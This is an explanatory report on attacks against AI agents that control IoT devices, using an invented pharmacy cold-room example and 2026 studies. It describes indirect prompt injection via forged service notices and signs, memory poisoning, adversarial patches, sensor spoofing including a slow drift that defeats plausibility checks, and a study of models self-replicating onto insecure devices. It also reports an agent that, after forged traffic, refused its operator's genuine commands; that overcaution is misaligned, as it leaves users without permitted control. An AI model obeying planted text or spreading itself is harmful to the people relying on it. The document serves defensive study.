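# Attack surfaces of IoT-connected AI agents

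## What is an IoT-connected AI agent, and where can an attacker reach it?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices that exchange data over a network, such as thermometers, cameras, door locks and pumps. For a long time, people automated these devices with fixed rules, such as starting the heater when the temperature fell below a set level. Later systems added machine-learning models that were each good at one task, such as predicting when a machine will need repair. An IoT-connected AI agent uses a large language model to read what the devices report, choose what to do and operate the devices. According to *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026), this lets the agent break a goal into steps, call outside software, keep a memory and change its plan when conditions change.

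Such agents already run in ordinary buildings. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a home-automation system in daily use. The system's three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, share control of lights, switches, a camera, motion sensors, a speaker and a microphone.

### From a sensor reading to a moving part

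In this invented example, with made-up figures, an AI agent manages a pharmacy cold room. The pharmacist wants the room at 5 °C, and the stock spoils outside 2 to 8 °C. Three temperature sensors report once a minute. The agent controls the compressor that cools the room and the lock on its door, both through an API (application programming interface, the set of commands a device or service accepts from other software). It keeps a memory of its past decisions and can consult a digital twin, a software model of the room that takes in the latest readings and predicts the temperature. It also exchanges messages with an agent that belongs to the supplier that maintains the compressor.

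One turn of the agent's loop runs as follows.

1. A sensor measures 5.4 °C and sends the figure out as telemetry, the general word for readings and status messages from devices. Telemetry often travels by MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. The device publishes its message under a named topic on a server, the MQTT broker, which passes it to every program that subscribes to that topic.
2. Software turns the message into a line of text or a field in a structured record. In the system that Zhan and colleagues studied, each message carries a sender's name, a type, a time, a tracking number and the content. Nothing in the default set-up proves that the named sender sent it.
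3. The software assembles a prompt: the operator's standing instructions, the pharmacist's request, the current state of the room, a description of each available tool, and material from memory. Sevinç and colleagues divide memory into a short-term part, which holds recent observations and the task in hand, and a long-term part, which holds past incidents and the habits of each device. The software looks up the relevant long-term entries at the moment of decision and copies them into the prompt.
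4. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments: run the compressor for ten minutes. It may try the plan on the digital twin first. In Home Assistant, a widely used home-automation platform, the software checks the arguments against a schema, a description of their permitted form, before it runs the tool. That catches a malformed request. A well-formed request to unlock the wrong door passes.
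5. The actuator, the part that changes the physical world, moves. The result goes back into the prompt and the model chooses again, until it has no further calls to make. Home Assistant's sample code stops after ten rounds.

Many agents discover and call outside software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* documentation describes sets of tools that let an AI application read information, control devices or manage the whole system, some of them open only to administrators. What an attacker can do through a tricked agent depends heavily on which of those sets the owner has switched on.

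The last step, in which the device carries out the agent's command, is quick. Zhan and colleagues timed 150 commands to a light, from when the agent published each command to when the light confirmed the change, and found a mean of 117 milliseconds. This excludes the time the model took to choose the command. They put the figure for a door lock at about 500 milliseconds. In both cases, a person has no time to step in after the model makes a bad choice.

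### Why nothing separates data from instructions

By the third step, the pharmacist's request, the temperature readings and an old note from the supplier are all in one stretch of text. A language model processes that text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. It has no separate place for instructions. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an attacker's text can therefore act as an instruction merely because the model reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is indirect when, instead of addressing the agent, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads for its task, such as a calendar entry or a device label.

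Database programmers met a similar problem in the 1990s. In SQL injection, a visitor types SQL, the database's query language, into a web form and the database runs it. The solution was the parameterised query, which sets the query's structure before the visitor's input arrives, so that the input can only be treated as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over to language models because ordinary language has no grammar like SQL's, which a parser can use to tell a command from a value, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper also cites measurements in which neither prompting nor further training reliably gave current models a usable separation between instructions and data.

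Developers put delimiters around outside text, label each source and give the model written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these measures as useful but says they create no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable".

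Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that perfect separation inside the model is out of reach. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses the same conversion for every token. The word "open" gets the same numbers whether the pharmacist typed it or a stranger wrote it on a label. Now suppose a detector has to work out from the numbers alone whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, and that both are equally likely beforehand. Its lowest possible error rate is

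P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie: 0 if their numbers follow the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred cases.

The overlap is certain at the initial conversion, because trusted and untrusted text share a vocabulary. Deeper in the network, the model has mixed in position and context, which might separate the two. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there but do not derive it. They reasonably cite known attacks as support, but relying on an assumption makes the theorem weaker than their phrase "mathematically impossible" suggests. The theorem also doesn't cover systems in which a separate program decides which tool calls may go ahead. In such a system, a fixed rule that keeps the cold room locked at night holds whatever the prompt contains.

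David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The supplier, for example, cannot open the pharmacy's door but could trick the agent into opening it. In *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) tell engineers to treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and check its output before anything runs.

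### The six channels in the cold room

A channel is a route by which information or commands pass into or out of the agent. The cold room has six.

- Sensors: an attacker who cools a probe, or interferes with its signal, changes the temperature that the agent takes to be real.
- Device APIs: the compressor and the lock accept commands and return status reports. An attacker with a stolen password can send false ones in either direction.
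- Prompts: the agent reads the pharmacist's requests, but also delivery notes, device names and service reports, and any of these can contain a sentence that works as a command.
- Memory: something false that enters the record of past decisions comes back whenever the software looks that record up.
- The digital twin: if its starting data or its model of the room is wrong, a harmful plan can pass the test.
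- Messages from other agents: the supplier's maintenance agent may itself be under an attacker's control.

These channels share equipment. In the system Zhan and colleagues studied, every agent decision, device command, status update and audit record passes through a single MQTT broker, so one stolen broker login gives an attacker access to several channels.

The list also differs from security researchers' lists for agents that only handle software. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's table of attack routes covers prompts, retrieved documents, tools, cloud APIs, memory, other agents and the supply chain, but has no row for sensors or digital twins.

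### Classing an attack by the first boundary it breaks

Different attacks can cause the same harm but need different fixes. Suppose the stock in the cold room spoils because the agent switched the compressor off. An attacker may have chilled a probe, or logged in to the broker and published false readings under a sensor's name. Both attacks mislead the agent about the room's temperature. Placing the probe better would address the first, and requiring proof of the sender's identity would address the second.

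*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues at Wuhan University, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that use language models and related systems. It classifies each attack by the first trust boundary the attack breaks, meaning the earliest place where the attacker acts directly on something the system relies on and makes it untrustworthy. It describes an attack as ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the entry point, M the method, P the path through later components and E the final effect. For the false readings in the cold room, the entry point is the messaging network and the method is impersonation. The path runs from the recorded temperature through the model's decision to the compressor command, and the effect is warm medicine.

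If someone tapes a written order to a wall and a robot's camera reads it correctly, Liu and colleagues use this rule to class the attack under the physical semantic environment. The camera worked, and the fault lies in giving the wall's text authority. If the attacker distorts the image itself, the entry point is the sensor. For mixed attacks, they supply twelve questions in a fixed order, and the first "yes" determines the entry point.

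The table below matches the survey's twelve surfaces to the cold room's six channels. This is an adaptation, since the survey concerns robots. The last column gives the number of attack records, out of 58, that involve each surface.

| Surface in the survey | Channel in the cold room | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | None: the fault is there before the agent runs | 16 |
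| User instruction | Prompts | 15 |
| Context, memory and retrieved documents | Memory; prompts, if the text arrives during the task | 2 |
| Physical semantic environment (signs, labels, screens) | Prompts | 10 |
| Perception and sensors | Sensors | 29 |
| World state and localisation | Digital twin | 4 |
| Reasoning and internal representations | None: inside the model | 12 |
| Task planning and goals | None: inside the agent | 17 |
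| Action, code and tool interfaces | Device APIs | 29 |
| Middleware, network and external services | Device APIs, including the MQTT broker | 6 |
| Communication between agents | Messages from other agents | 4 |
| Execution control and availability | Device APIs, at the actuator | 5 |

The model, the agent's reasoning and its plans are surfaces with no channel of their own. A poisoned model arrives with the installation, before any of the six routes is open. An outsider usually reaches the reasoning and plans through another channel, in which case Liu and colleagues count them as part of the path. World state matches the digital twin only loosely, because in a robot it also includes the position of the robot's own joints.

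### How unevenly researchers have looked

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records up to 15 August 2026. Sensors and action interfaces each appear in half of them. Memory and context appear in two. The survey describes one of those as poisoning worked examples in the prompt, and the other as bringing in untrusted context through several kinds of input at once. World state and communication between agents appear in four records each. This collection therefore contains very little attack research on half of the cold room's channels.

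The larger numbers are also easy to misread. A record can carry several labels, so the column adds up to 149, or about two and a half surfaces per record. The labels cover an attack's path as well as its entry point. An attack that starts with a malicious request from the user and ends in a dangerous robot command also counts under action interfaces, so 29 overstates how many attacks begin there. In addition, 25 of the 58 records concern vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written goal directly into movements. Much of the sensor work consists of printed patches and textures that mislead such a model's vision, whereas the cold room has three thermometers and no camera.

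Liu and colleagues warn against treating the counts as a measure of risk. In their view, the counts show what researchers have studied, which depends partly on the popularity of vision-language-action models and on how easy it is to build tests for images and movements. They add that memory, cloud services and fleets of cooperating machines may matter a great deal in working systems, even if few papers cover them.

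### False instructions and false facts

An attacker can send two kinds of content through these channels. The first is a false instruction, which the agent obeys as if it came from its user. In the cold room example, the attacker edits a service report to include a sentence telling the agent to release the door lock. The agent reads the report to find out when the compressor was last maintained, and it unlocks the door even though the pharmacist never asked it to.

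A false fact is data from the attacker that leads the agent to do harm while it still follows its user's real instructions. Suppose the attacker makes all three sensors read 4 °C too low. A room at 5 °C appears to be at 1 °C, so the agent lets it warm up until the sensors read 5 °C. The true temperature is then 9 °C, one degree above the limit, although the agent did what the pharmacist wanted based on the evidence it had. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between instruction integrity and fact integrity. They note that forged facts can look more harmless than an open attempt to take over the model, and so can get past defences that inspect content.

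A channel's format limits what an attacker can send through it. A field that accepts only a number can't hold a sentence, so an attacker can use it for little more than a false fact. Free text, such as a device name, a memory entry or a message from another agent, can carry false facts or instructions.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose the supplier's agent falsely reports that the pharmacist has approved a technician's visit tonight. The receiving agent unlocks the door because the pharmacist's own rules admit approved visitors. The message therefore counts as a false fact rather than a command, and a filter that searches incoming text for commands will miss it.

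## How do these attacks differ from ordinary attacks on IoT devices?

In an ordinary attack on an IoT device, the attacker takes control of the device or of an account that can operate it. Attackers usually get in through an unchanged factory password, a known but unpatched flaw in the firmware (the software built into the device), or a control page that anyone on the internet can open.

The best-known example is Mirai, malicious software from 2016. It searched the internet for home routers, cameras and similar devices and tried a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords on each. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a large group of machines under one operator's control that could flood a target with traffic. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the criminals behind it aimed at Sony's PlayStation Network but also hit Dyn, a company that helps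 browsers find websites by name. Many people in the United States and parts of Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a 2017 paper on Mirai, told Engadget that researchers had not expected attackers to have any use for such devices.

Ten years later, attackers used similar weaknesses to spoil food. In October 2026, they raised the temperature of fridges and freezers in hundreds of shops, most of them in France. The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026) reports that it happened again on 2 November in Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the security company Synacktiv, explained in the article that operators normally set the temperature on a password-protected web page. These pages should be on a closed network, but some were open to the internet.

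Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the French fridges were "connected directly to the internet with default passwords", according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026). Danfoss, the Danish maker of many of the controllers, said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received security updates.

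One Swedish shop found its equipment set to 50 °C. Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* (2026) notes that this was a setting, which doesn't establish that the food got that warm. A Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 worth of meat after the temperature in the shop's fridges rose as high as 18 °C, according to Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe*.

Paul Chichester, also of the British centre, told reporters that "this wasn't an AI attack". Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said there was no evidence of AI and that the techniques did not require it. Both spoke within two days of the November attacks, before investigators had identified anyone. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe's Supermarkets* reports that the exact method of entry is still not public, and that no authority has confirmed a breach of medical refrigeration.

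### Two ways to switch off the compressor

The pharmacy cold room from the previous section could lose its cooling in the same way. An attacker finds the compressor's control page on the internet, logs in with a stolen password and switches the compressor off without involving the AI agent.

Now suppose the compressor has a strong password, current firmware and no direct connection to the internet, so that only the agent can operate it. The attacker emails the pharmacy a service notice in the supplier's name, claiming that the compressor is leaking refrigerant and must stay off until a technician arrives. The agent reads the notice because it handles the supplier's notices, and it sends the command to switch the compressor off because the pharmacist has told it to act on safety warnings. The command has the right format and carries the agent's valid credentials, so the compressor switches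 off.

| | Stolen device password | Misled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A working login and a network route to the compressor | A way to put text or readings where the agent will take them in |
| Trace left | A login or command that matches no decision by the agent | A normal command from the agent, with the cause in something it read |
| What a patch can repair | An update closes a firmware flaw; a new password shuts out the thief | Nothing in the compressor, which has no fault |
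| Persistence | Until someone changes the password and removes anything the attacker installed | As long as the notice stays in the inbox or the agent's memory |
| Spread | To devices with the same password or flaw | To agents that receive the same notice, whatever make of compressor they run |

Whether an investigator can tell the two attacks apart depends on what the pharmacy records. If the attacker steals the agent's own credentials, the compressor's log looks the same as it would if a forged notice had misled the agent. The investigator then has to compare the log with the agent's list of tool calls. A logged command with no matching call points to theft. Finding the forged notice also requires a saved copy of the text that the agent read before it decided.

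The fixes differ even more. A firmware update can close a known flaw on every controller that receives it. Training the language model to reject every notice like this one would not solve the problem, because some such notices are true and a leaking compressor may need to be switched off. The agent needs a way to check whether the supplier sent the notice, such as calling a number the pharmacy already has.

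An attack can also use both routes, breaking into a device in the ordinary way and then using it to give the agent false information. Researchers at Claroty, an industrial security company, found flaws in two widely used refrigeration controllers, the Danfoss AK-SM 800A and the Copeland XWEB Pro. Food & Drink Business reports that the flaws would have let an attacker manipulate the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures. Both makers have issued fixes. In the cold room, an agent relying on a compromised controller would receive a reading of 5 °C and take no action while the stock warmed up.

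### What carries over from older systems

Engineers who built factory control systems, robots and large web services faced many of these problems long before language models existed. Zhan and colleagues at Imperial College London argue that the established solutions apply directly to the network between agents and devices.

One remedy is to authenticate each message. In a common version, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Adding a number that works only once stops an attacker from recording a genuine command and resending it later. The broker in the Imperial College test system accepted both forged and repeated commands because it lacked such checks.

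Agents can also keep one shared record of the current state. The agents in the test system originally sent each other full copies of their task details, and the copies stopped matching within minutes. The researchers added a common record in Git, a tool for tracking versions of files, so that every agent could check the same version and conflicting changes became visible.

In the cold room, authentication would stop the first attack if the compressor accepted only messages coded with a key the thief did not have. In the second attack, the agent would correctly authenticate its own harmful command, so the compressor would accept it. Authenticating the supplier's notices would expose the forged email, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over the supplier's systems and sent notices from there.

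Zhan and colleagues think the older methods' assumptions about participants don't hold for AI agents. Traditional distributed systems are designed on the assumption that programs have fixed abilities and respond to the same input in the same way. An agent built on a language model can behave differently from one run to the next, and an attacker's text can change what it does. In the researchers' own tests, after they sent a series of forged messages, the coordinating agent began to treat all traffic on the broker as suspect and refused the operator's genuine commands. A person had to confirm them through Telegram, a separate messaging service. The researchers argue that a conventional program would not "decide" to distrust its channel because of what the messages said.

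Login systems have also long locked out their rightful users after someone else entered too many wrong passwords, and attackers have deliberately exploited this. But a programmer chooses the password limit in advance and can test it. Nobody chose a limit for the coordinating agent, so its owners could not have looked up how many forged messages it would take.

The researchers conclude that agents need both the older network protections and defences made for language models. The reasoning is sound, but they studied only one home system and did not build or test message authentication on it. Their work therefore does not establish how much overhead authentication would add on small devices or how often it would fail in practice.

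### Anthropic's warning about self-spreading agents

AI can also be the attacker. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn of a model that would break into cheap connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens, copy itself onto them and run there without human control. The victim doesn't need to have an AI agent, only a device that is badly protected and powerful enough to run all or part of a model.

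Zhou and Freeman tested parts of this process. A model with 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Researchers also connected 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run a somewhat larger model. Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that rate, a 100-token paragraph takes more than four minutes.

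The researchers tested spreading on eight simulated Android devices, each with a debugging port that they had left open without a password. GLM-5.2 moved from device to device and got a model running on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, too many for the simulated devices to hold, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. Small models could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

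The success rate of new copies of the AI rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when they received records of what earlier copies had done, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think small self-replicating models are possible soon after that, and that such a model might take days to double its number of copies. Anthropic writes in its post that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which The Irish Times quotes in *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV*.

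Specialists who spoke to Engadget broadly agree with the direction but dispute the details. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have expected serious worry to start in the summer of 2027. Bailey objects that the break-in was trivial, that the network was simulated, and that splitting a model across several machines is not the same as a worm copying itself whole. He expects attackers to install a small, remotely controlled program on each device. He thinks AI would mainly save attackers the work of adapting their software to each new kind of device, which Mirai's creators had to do by hand.

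Such a worm would also be fairly conspicuous. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that newly infected devices would download several gigabytes, and that the worm would have to spread more slowly to stay hidden. By contrast, the forged notice in the cold room is one short email like those the agent regularly receives.

### Is most of the risk still poor device security?

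Bailey thinks the right response to AI worms is much like existing security work: installing updates, isolating devices and using good passwords. Carignan complains that organisations spend heavily on AI while the equipment that keeps food cold has had no funding since it was installed.

An attacker who can log in with a default password has no reason to deceive an AI agent with a convincing service notice, and recent incidents support this view. The attackers who targeted refrigeration systems apparently needed no AI, and nothing in the reports suggests that they had to deceive one. Cybernews cites the security company Forescout's count of nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. Zhan and colleagues open their paper with a breach of about 7,000 DJI Romo robot vacuums through compromised credentials.

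These incidents are weaker evidence about buildings run by an agent, because those buildings are still new and probably few. Attacks on agents may also be harder to count. If the agent switches the compressor off with a valid command, the pharmacist may blame the loss on a software error and never look for an attacker.

An agent can also expose a device that its owner has protected well. Tellier's advice amounts to keeping the controls on a closed network. Suppose the pharmacy does this, then gives its agent access to both that network and its email. A stranger still can't connect to the compressor, but can now email an agent that can, so the building is less secure even though the device's own protections haven't changed. Owners should still deal with passwords and updates first, because those repairs are cheap and attacks on these weaknesses are already happening. After that, much of the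 remaining risk comes from what the agent reads and what it is allowed to do.

### What device-security rules require

Laws and standards now include several of the basic precautions. Britain's PSTI Act bans easily guessable default passwords on connected consumer devices. ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer IoT products, also prohibits universal default passwords and calls for manufacturers to accept vulnerability reports and keep software updated. Because the standard is for consumer products, it doesn't cover a supermarket's refrigeration controller.

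The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is broader, covering most hardware and software that connects to a network. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, make the default settings secure and supply security updates. Danfoss says that version 4 of the software for its AK-SM 800A controller has strong security settings by default, partly to comply with the Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements from December 2027, and to older products only if someone substantially modifies them. Many of the discontinued controllers in European shops could therefore stay in use as they are.

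Neither the ETSI standard nor the Act deals directly with misleading content. The standard requires devices to validate the data they receive, and the Act requires products to protect data and commands from unauthorised changes. The forged service notice would satisfy both requirements because it is well-formed text, it arrives exactly as its sender wrote it, and the command that follows comes from an authorised agent.

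The Act does have a more general requirement that a product's security be appropriate to its risks. A regulator could reasonably apply that to agent software sold in the EU and expect its maker to plan for forged notices. The compressor could still be switched off even if its manufacturer met every requirement.

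## How can an attacker mislead an agent through its sensors?

An attacker near a sensor can use light, sound, radio interference or a specially printed pattern to corrupt its signal, making it report something that isn't there. The attacker can also place a sign, a screen or a television voice within range of a working sensor, and the agent wrongly obeys it. Liu and colleagues class these attacks separately and explain that the first calls for a sturdier sensor or model, while the second calls for rules about who may give the agent orders.

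### How a false signal enters a sensor

A sensor contains a transducer, a part that turns sound, light, heat or movement into a voltage. Circuits amplify the voltage, filter it and convert it into numbers. The agent receives only the numbers, so it can't tell whether a voice moved a microphone's membrane or something else produced the same voltage.

Researchers attacked sensors long before AI agents existed, as Lu, Chen and colleagues recount in *Phantom Menace* (2025). DolphinAttack (2017) used ultrasound to send voice assistants commands that people can't hear. A microphone's circuits slightly distort strong ultrasound, and the distortion produces a signal in the range of speech. In 2020, Sugawara and colleagues got a similar result by shining a laser of varying brightness at a microphone.

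Many motion sensors contain a tiny weight on springs. Sound at the weight's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor reports movement that never happened. The Poltergeist attack (2021) used this against cameras with image stabilisation, which shift the picture to cancel out shaking. When the motion sensor reports false shaking, the correction blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

A bright laser can also overwhelm a camera's light-sensitive chip. Many cameras read the image one line at a time, so a rapidly flickering laser leaves coloured stripes across it. Radio interference can disrupt the link between the chip and the processor, so the processor loses lines or joins parts of different frames.

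The wire to a thermometer in the pharmacy's cold room can act as an aerial, so an attacker could distort the reading with radio signals, though chilling the probe with an ice pack would be easier.

### Corrupted signals on a real robot arm

Early tests on robots mostly distorted images in software. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024), for example, used formulas to add blur and noise and to change brightness. Lu and colleagues instead recorded or modelled eight physical attacks, six on cameras and two on microphones. They tested the attacks in simulation, then carried them out on a Franka Panda arm with two cameras and a microphone.

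Four vision-language-action models took turns controlling the arm to pick up a block and put it somewhere else. The table gives the number of successes in ten attempts, so a low number means the attack worked.

| Attack on the real arm | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Blinding laser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
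| Cut image from radio interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes from a laser | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spoken instruction drowned out | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Inaudible instruction added | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In 19 of 24 combinations of attack and model, the camera attacks kept the arm from ever completing the task. But each combination had only ten attempts, and a model that really succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten in about one set out of 18. OpenVLA also failed half its attempts without any attack.

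A failed task doesn't mean the attacker controlled the arm. Lu and colleagues saw it drop objects, hit things, pick up the wrong item and move erratically. Those failures may be enough for an attacker who wants to cause damage, but opening a particular door would take much more precision.

The effect of the added voice instruction varied the most between models. OpenVLA-OFT, which is designed to follow language closely, failed every time, while the two π0 models were hardly affected. Lu and colleagues suggest that the π0 models may have memorised which action goes with which scene. If so, the attack had little effect on them partly because instructions, including the user's, have little influence on their actions.

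### Printed patterns

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, optimised by a computer to disrupt how a model reads an image, that usually looks like meaningless colours to a person. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested a patch called VLA-Hijack in simulation. The researchers optimised it on one group of tasks and then tested it on four groups. With the patch, OpenVLA completed at most 7% of the tasks in any group, and π0 completed between 8% and 40%. Without an attack, in Lu and colleagues' simulations of the same four groups, OpenVLA completed 54% to 88% and π0 completed 85% to 99%.

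Most patches work well only against the model they were designed for. *When Robots Obey the Patch*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, presents a method for making a single physical patch that also works on models the attacker has never examined.

Patches seem less effective against a model that describes a scene in words before it chooses an action. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used patches to try to make such a model, LLaVA-1.6, land a drone on the wrong roof. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time. Enlarging it to 64% raised the rate to 40%, but nobody could hide a patch that large. The researchers had far more success with readable words.

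### Signs that the agent should have ignored

Burbano and colleagues used one language model to suggest short phrases for a sign and tested each phrase on the model they wanted to fool. An optimiser then chose among the successful phrases and adjusted the colours. They tried the signs on GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The three tasks were choosing a roof for an emergency landing, driving a car and finding a police car from the air.

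On images that the optimiser had not used, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 71% of landing cases, 82% of driving cases and 91% of police-car cases. InternVL did so in 52%, 51% and 67% of cases respectively, but it already gave that answer in 15% to 33% of cases without a sign, so the attack added less than these success rates suggest.

The researchers also printed signs and placed them near a small robotic vehicle whose path another vehicle was blocking. They scored these trials on photographs from the first vehicle's camera. GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the blocking vehicle, and 93% with it at the side. InternVL's rate rose from 17% without a sign to 54% and 42%, respectively. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a possible collision but still included an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

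In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used plainer notes that weren't optimised for a particular model. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note below the baskets. Each model had to say which item the robot should pick up and where it should go, but no robot arm carried out the answers. Across 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B.

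Spelling out the whole sorting rule in the user's command did not protect the robot. The attack success rate rose to 31.8% for GPT-4o and 41.2% for Gemini. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's reasoning mentioned the note.

Neither team tested a model released in 2026. The gap between Qwen and the other two shows how much the rate depends on the model, so these percentages may not hold for newer models.

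Wearable devices have the same weakness. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines misleading text around people wearing AI smart glasses. A wrong answer from the glasses can endanger the wearer.

A voice from a television can mislead an agent in the same way as a sign, even when the sensor works correctly. Suppose the cold-room agent takes spoken requests through a microphone, and a television in the pharmacy plays a voice asking for the door to be unlocked. The microphone picks up a real sound and the software transcribes it correctly, but the text doesn't show that the request came from the television rather than the pharmacist. An ultrasonic attack could produce the same text, but a filter that blocks ultrasound wouldn't block the television's voice.

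### How one wrong reading leads to the next

An agent's actions change what its sensors report next. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which an error in observation causes an error in action, which causes a new error in observation. For example, if a false image makes a robot arm reach too far left, its wrist camera then films the table from an unexpected angle. The model may have had little training on such views, so its next movement may be worse.

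Some models predict several movements at once, a technique called action chunking. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how small deviations within a chunk can add up while the robot's overall plan looks unchanged. The robot may be off course before the model uses a new image.

Feedback can hide the sensor error in the cold room. In the earlier example, three sensors read 4 °C too low. Once the room has warmed to 9 °C, every reading matches the pharmacist's request, and the agent's records show a success.

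Feedback can also correct a mistake. If one false reading makes the agent switch the compressor off, a correct reading a minute later can make it switch the compressor back on before the room warms much. A drone that descends towards the wrong roof may have far less time to recover.

### Why a photograph doesn't predict the outcome

A test on a still image ends when the model names an action, but whether that action causes harm depends on the surroundings. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to move forward, which is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff. Liu and colleagues add that many harmful plans fail because the robot can't reach the object or its collision limits stop it.

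The number of images matters too. Suppose a sign fools a model in 27% of images, and the robot takes five images before it finishes its task. If one wrong decision is enough to cause harm, and the five decisions are independent, the chance of harm is

1 − (1 − 0.27)⁵ ≈ 79%.

If the robot acts only when at least three of the five decisions agree, the chance falls to about 13%. Real decisions are rarely independent because consecutive images look alike, but the same score on photographs can still correspond to very different physical risks.

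A moving camera also changes how the sign looks. A sign that Burbano and colleagues optimised for a single landing image succeeded 84% of the time on that image but only 48% on new ones. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore treats finding a good place for the text as a separate part of the attack.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone kept moving and taking new images. With the sign present, it landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs, and it never did so without the sign. The rate on separate images was 71% to 73%. These results are only loosely comparable because the hazard on the roof was debris in the simulator and people in the images.

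Simulated tests can give a misleading picture of how an attack affects a physical robot. In Lu, Chen and colleagues' simulator, π0 completed between 77% and 98% of its tasks under the strongest projected image, close to its normal performance. On the real arm, it succeeded in one attempt in ten. The real task and training data were different, so the projector may not explain the whole drop. But the result fits poorly with the researchers' statement that their simulated and physical findings strongly agree.

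### Protecting the sensor

Metal shielding around a sensor and its cable reduces radio interference. Soft material around a motion sensor absorbs sound. A filter can block ultrasound if it acts before the circuits turn the ultrasound into a speech-like signal. A camera that exposes all its lines at once avoids laser stripes. Each of these measures blocks one kind of interference, but none would stop an attacker from changing the temperature at a probe by holding an ice pack against it.

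Software can also check whether a reading is physically possible. Suppose it is 20 °C outside the cold room and 5 °C inside. With the compressor off, the room warms at a rate of roughly

(20 − 5) ÷ τ

where τ is a time that depends on the insulation and the contents. If τ is five hours, the room warms by 3 °C an hour, or 0.05 °C a minute. The software can work out the fastest possible cooling in a similar way. An ice pack would make the reading fall faster than the compressor could cool the room, so the check would reject it.

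An attacker could lower the readings by a further 0.02 °C each minute. The agent would let the room warm at the same rate, so the display would stay at 5 °C. After 200 minutes the room would be at 9 °C, and no reading would have looked impossible. Comparing several sensors helps only if the attacker has not shifted them all.

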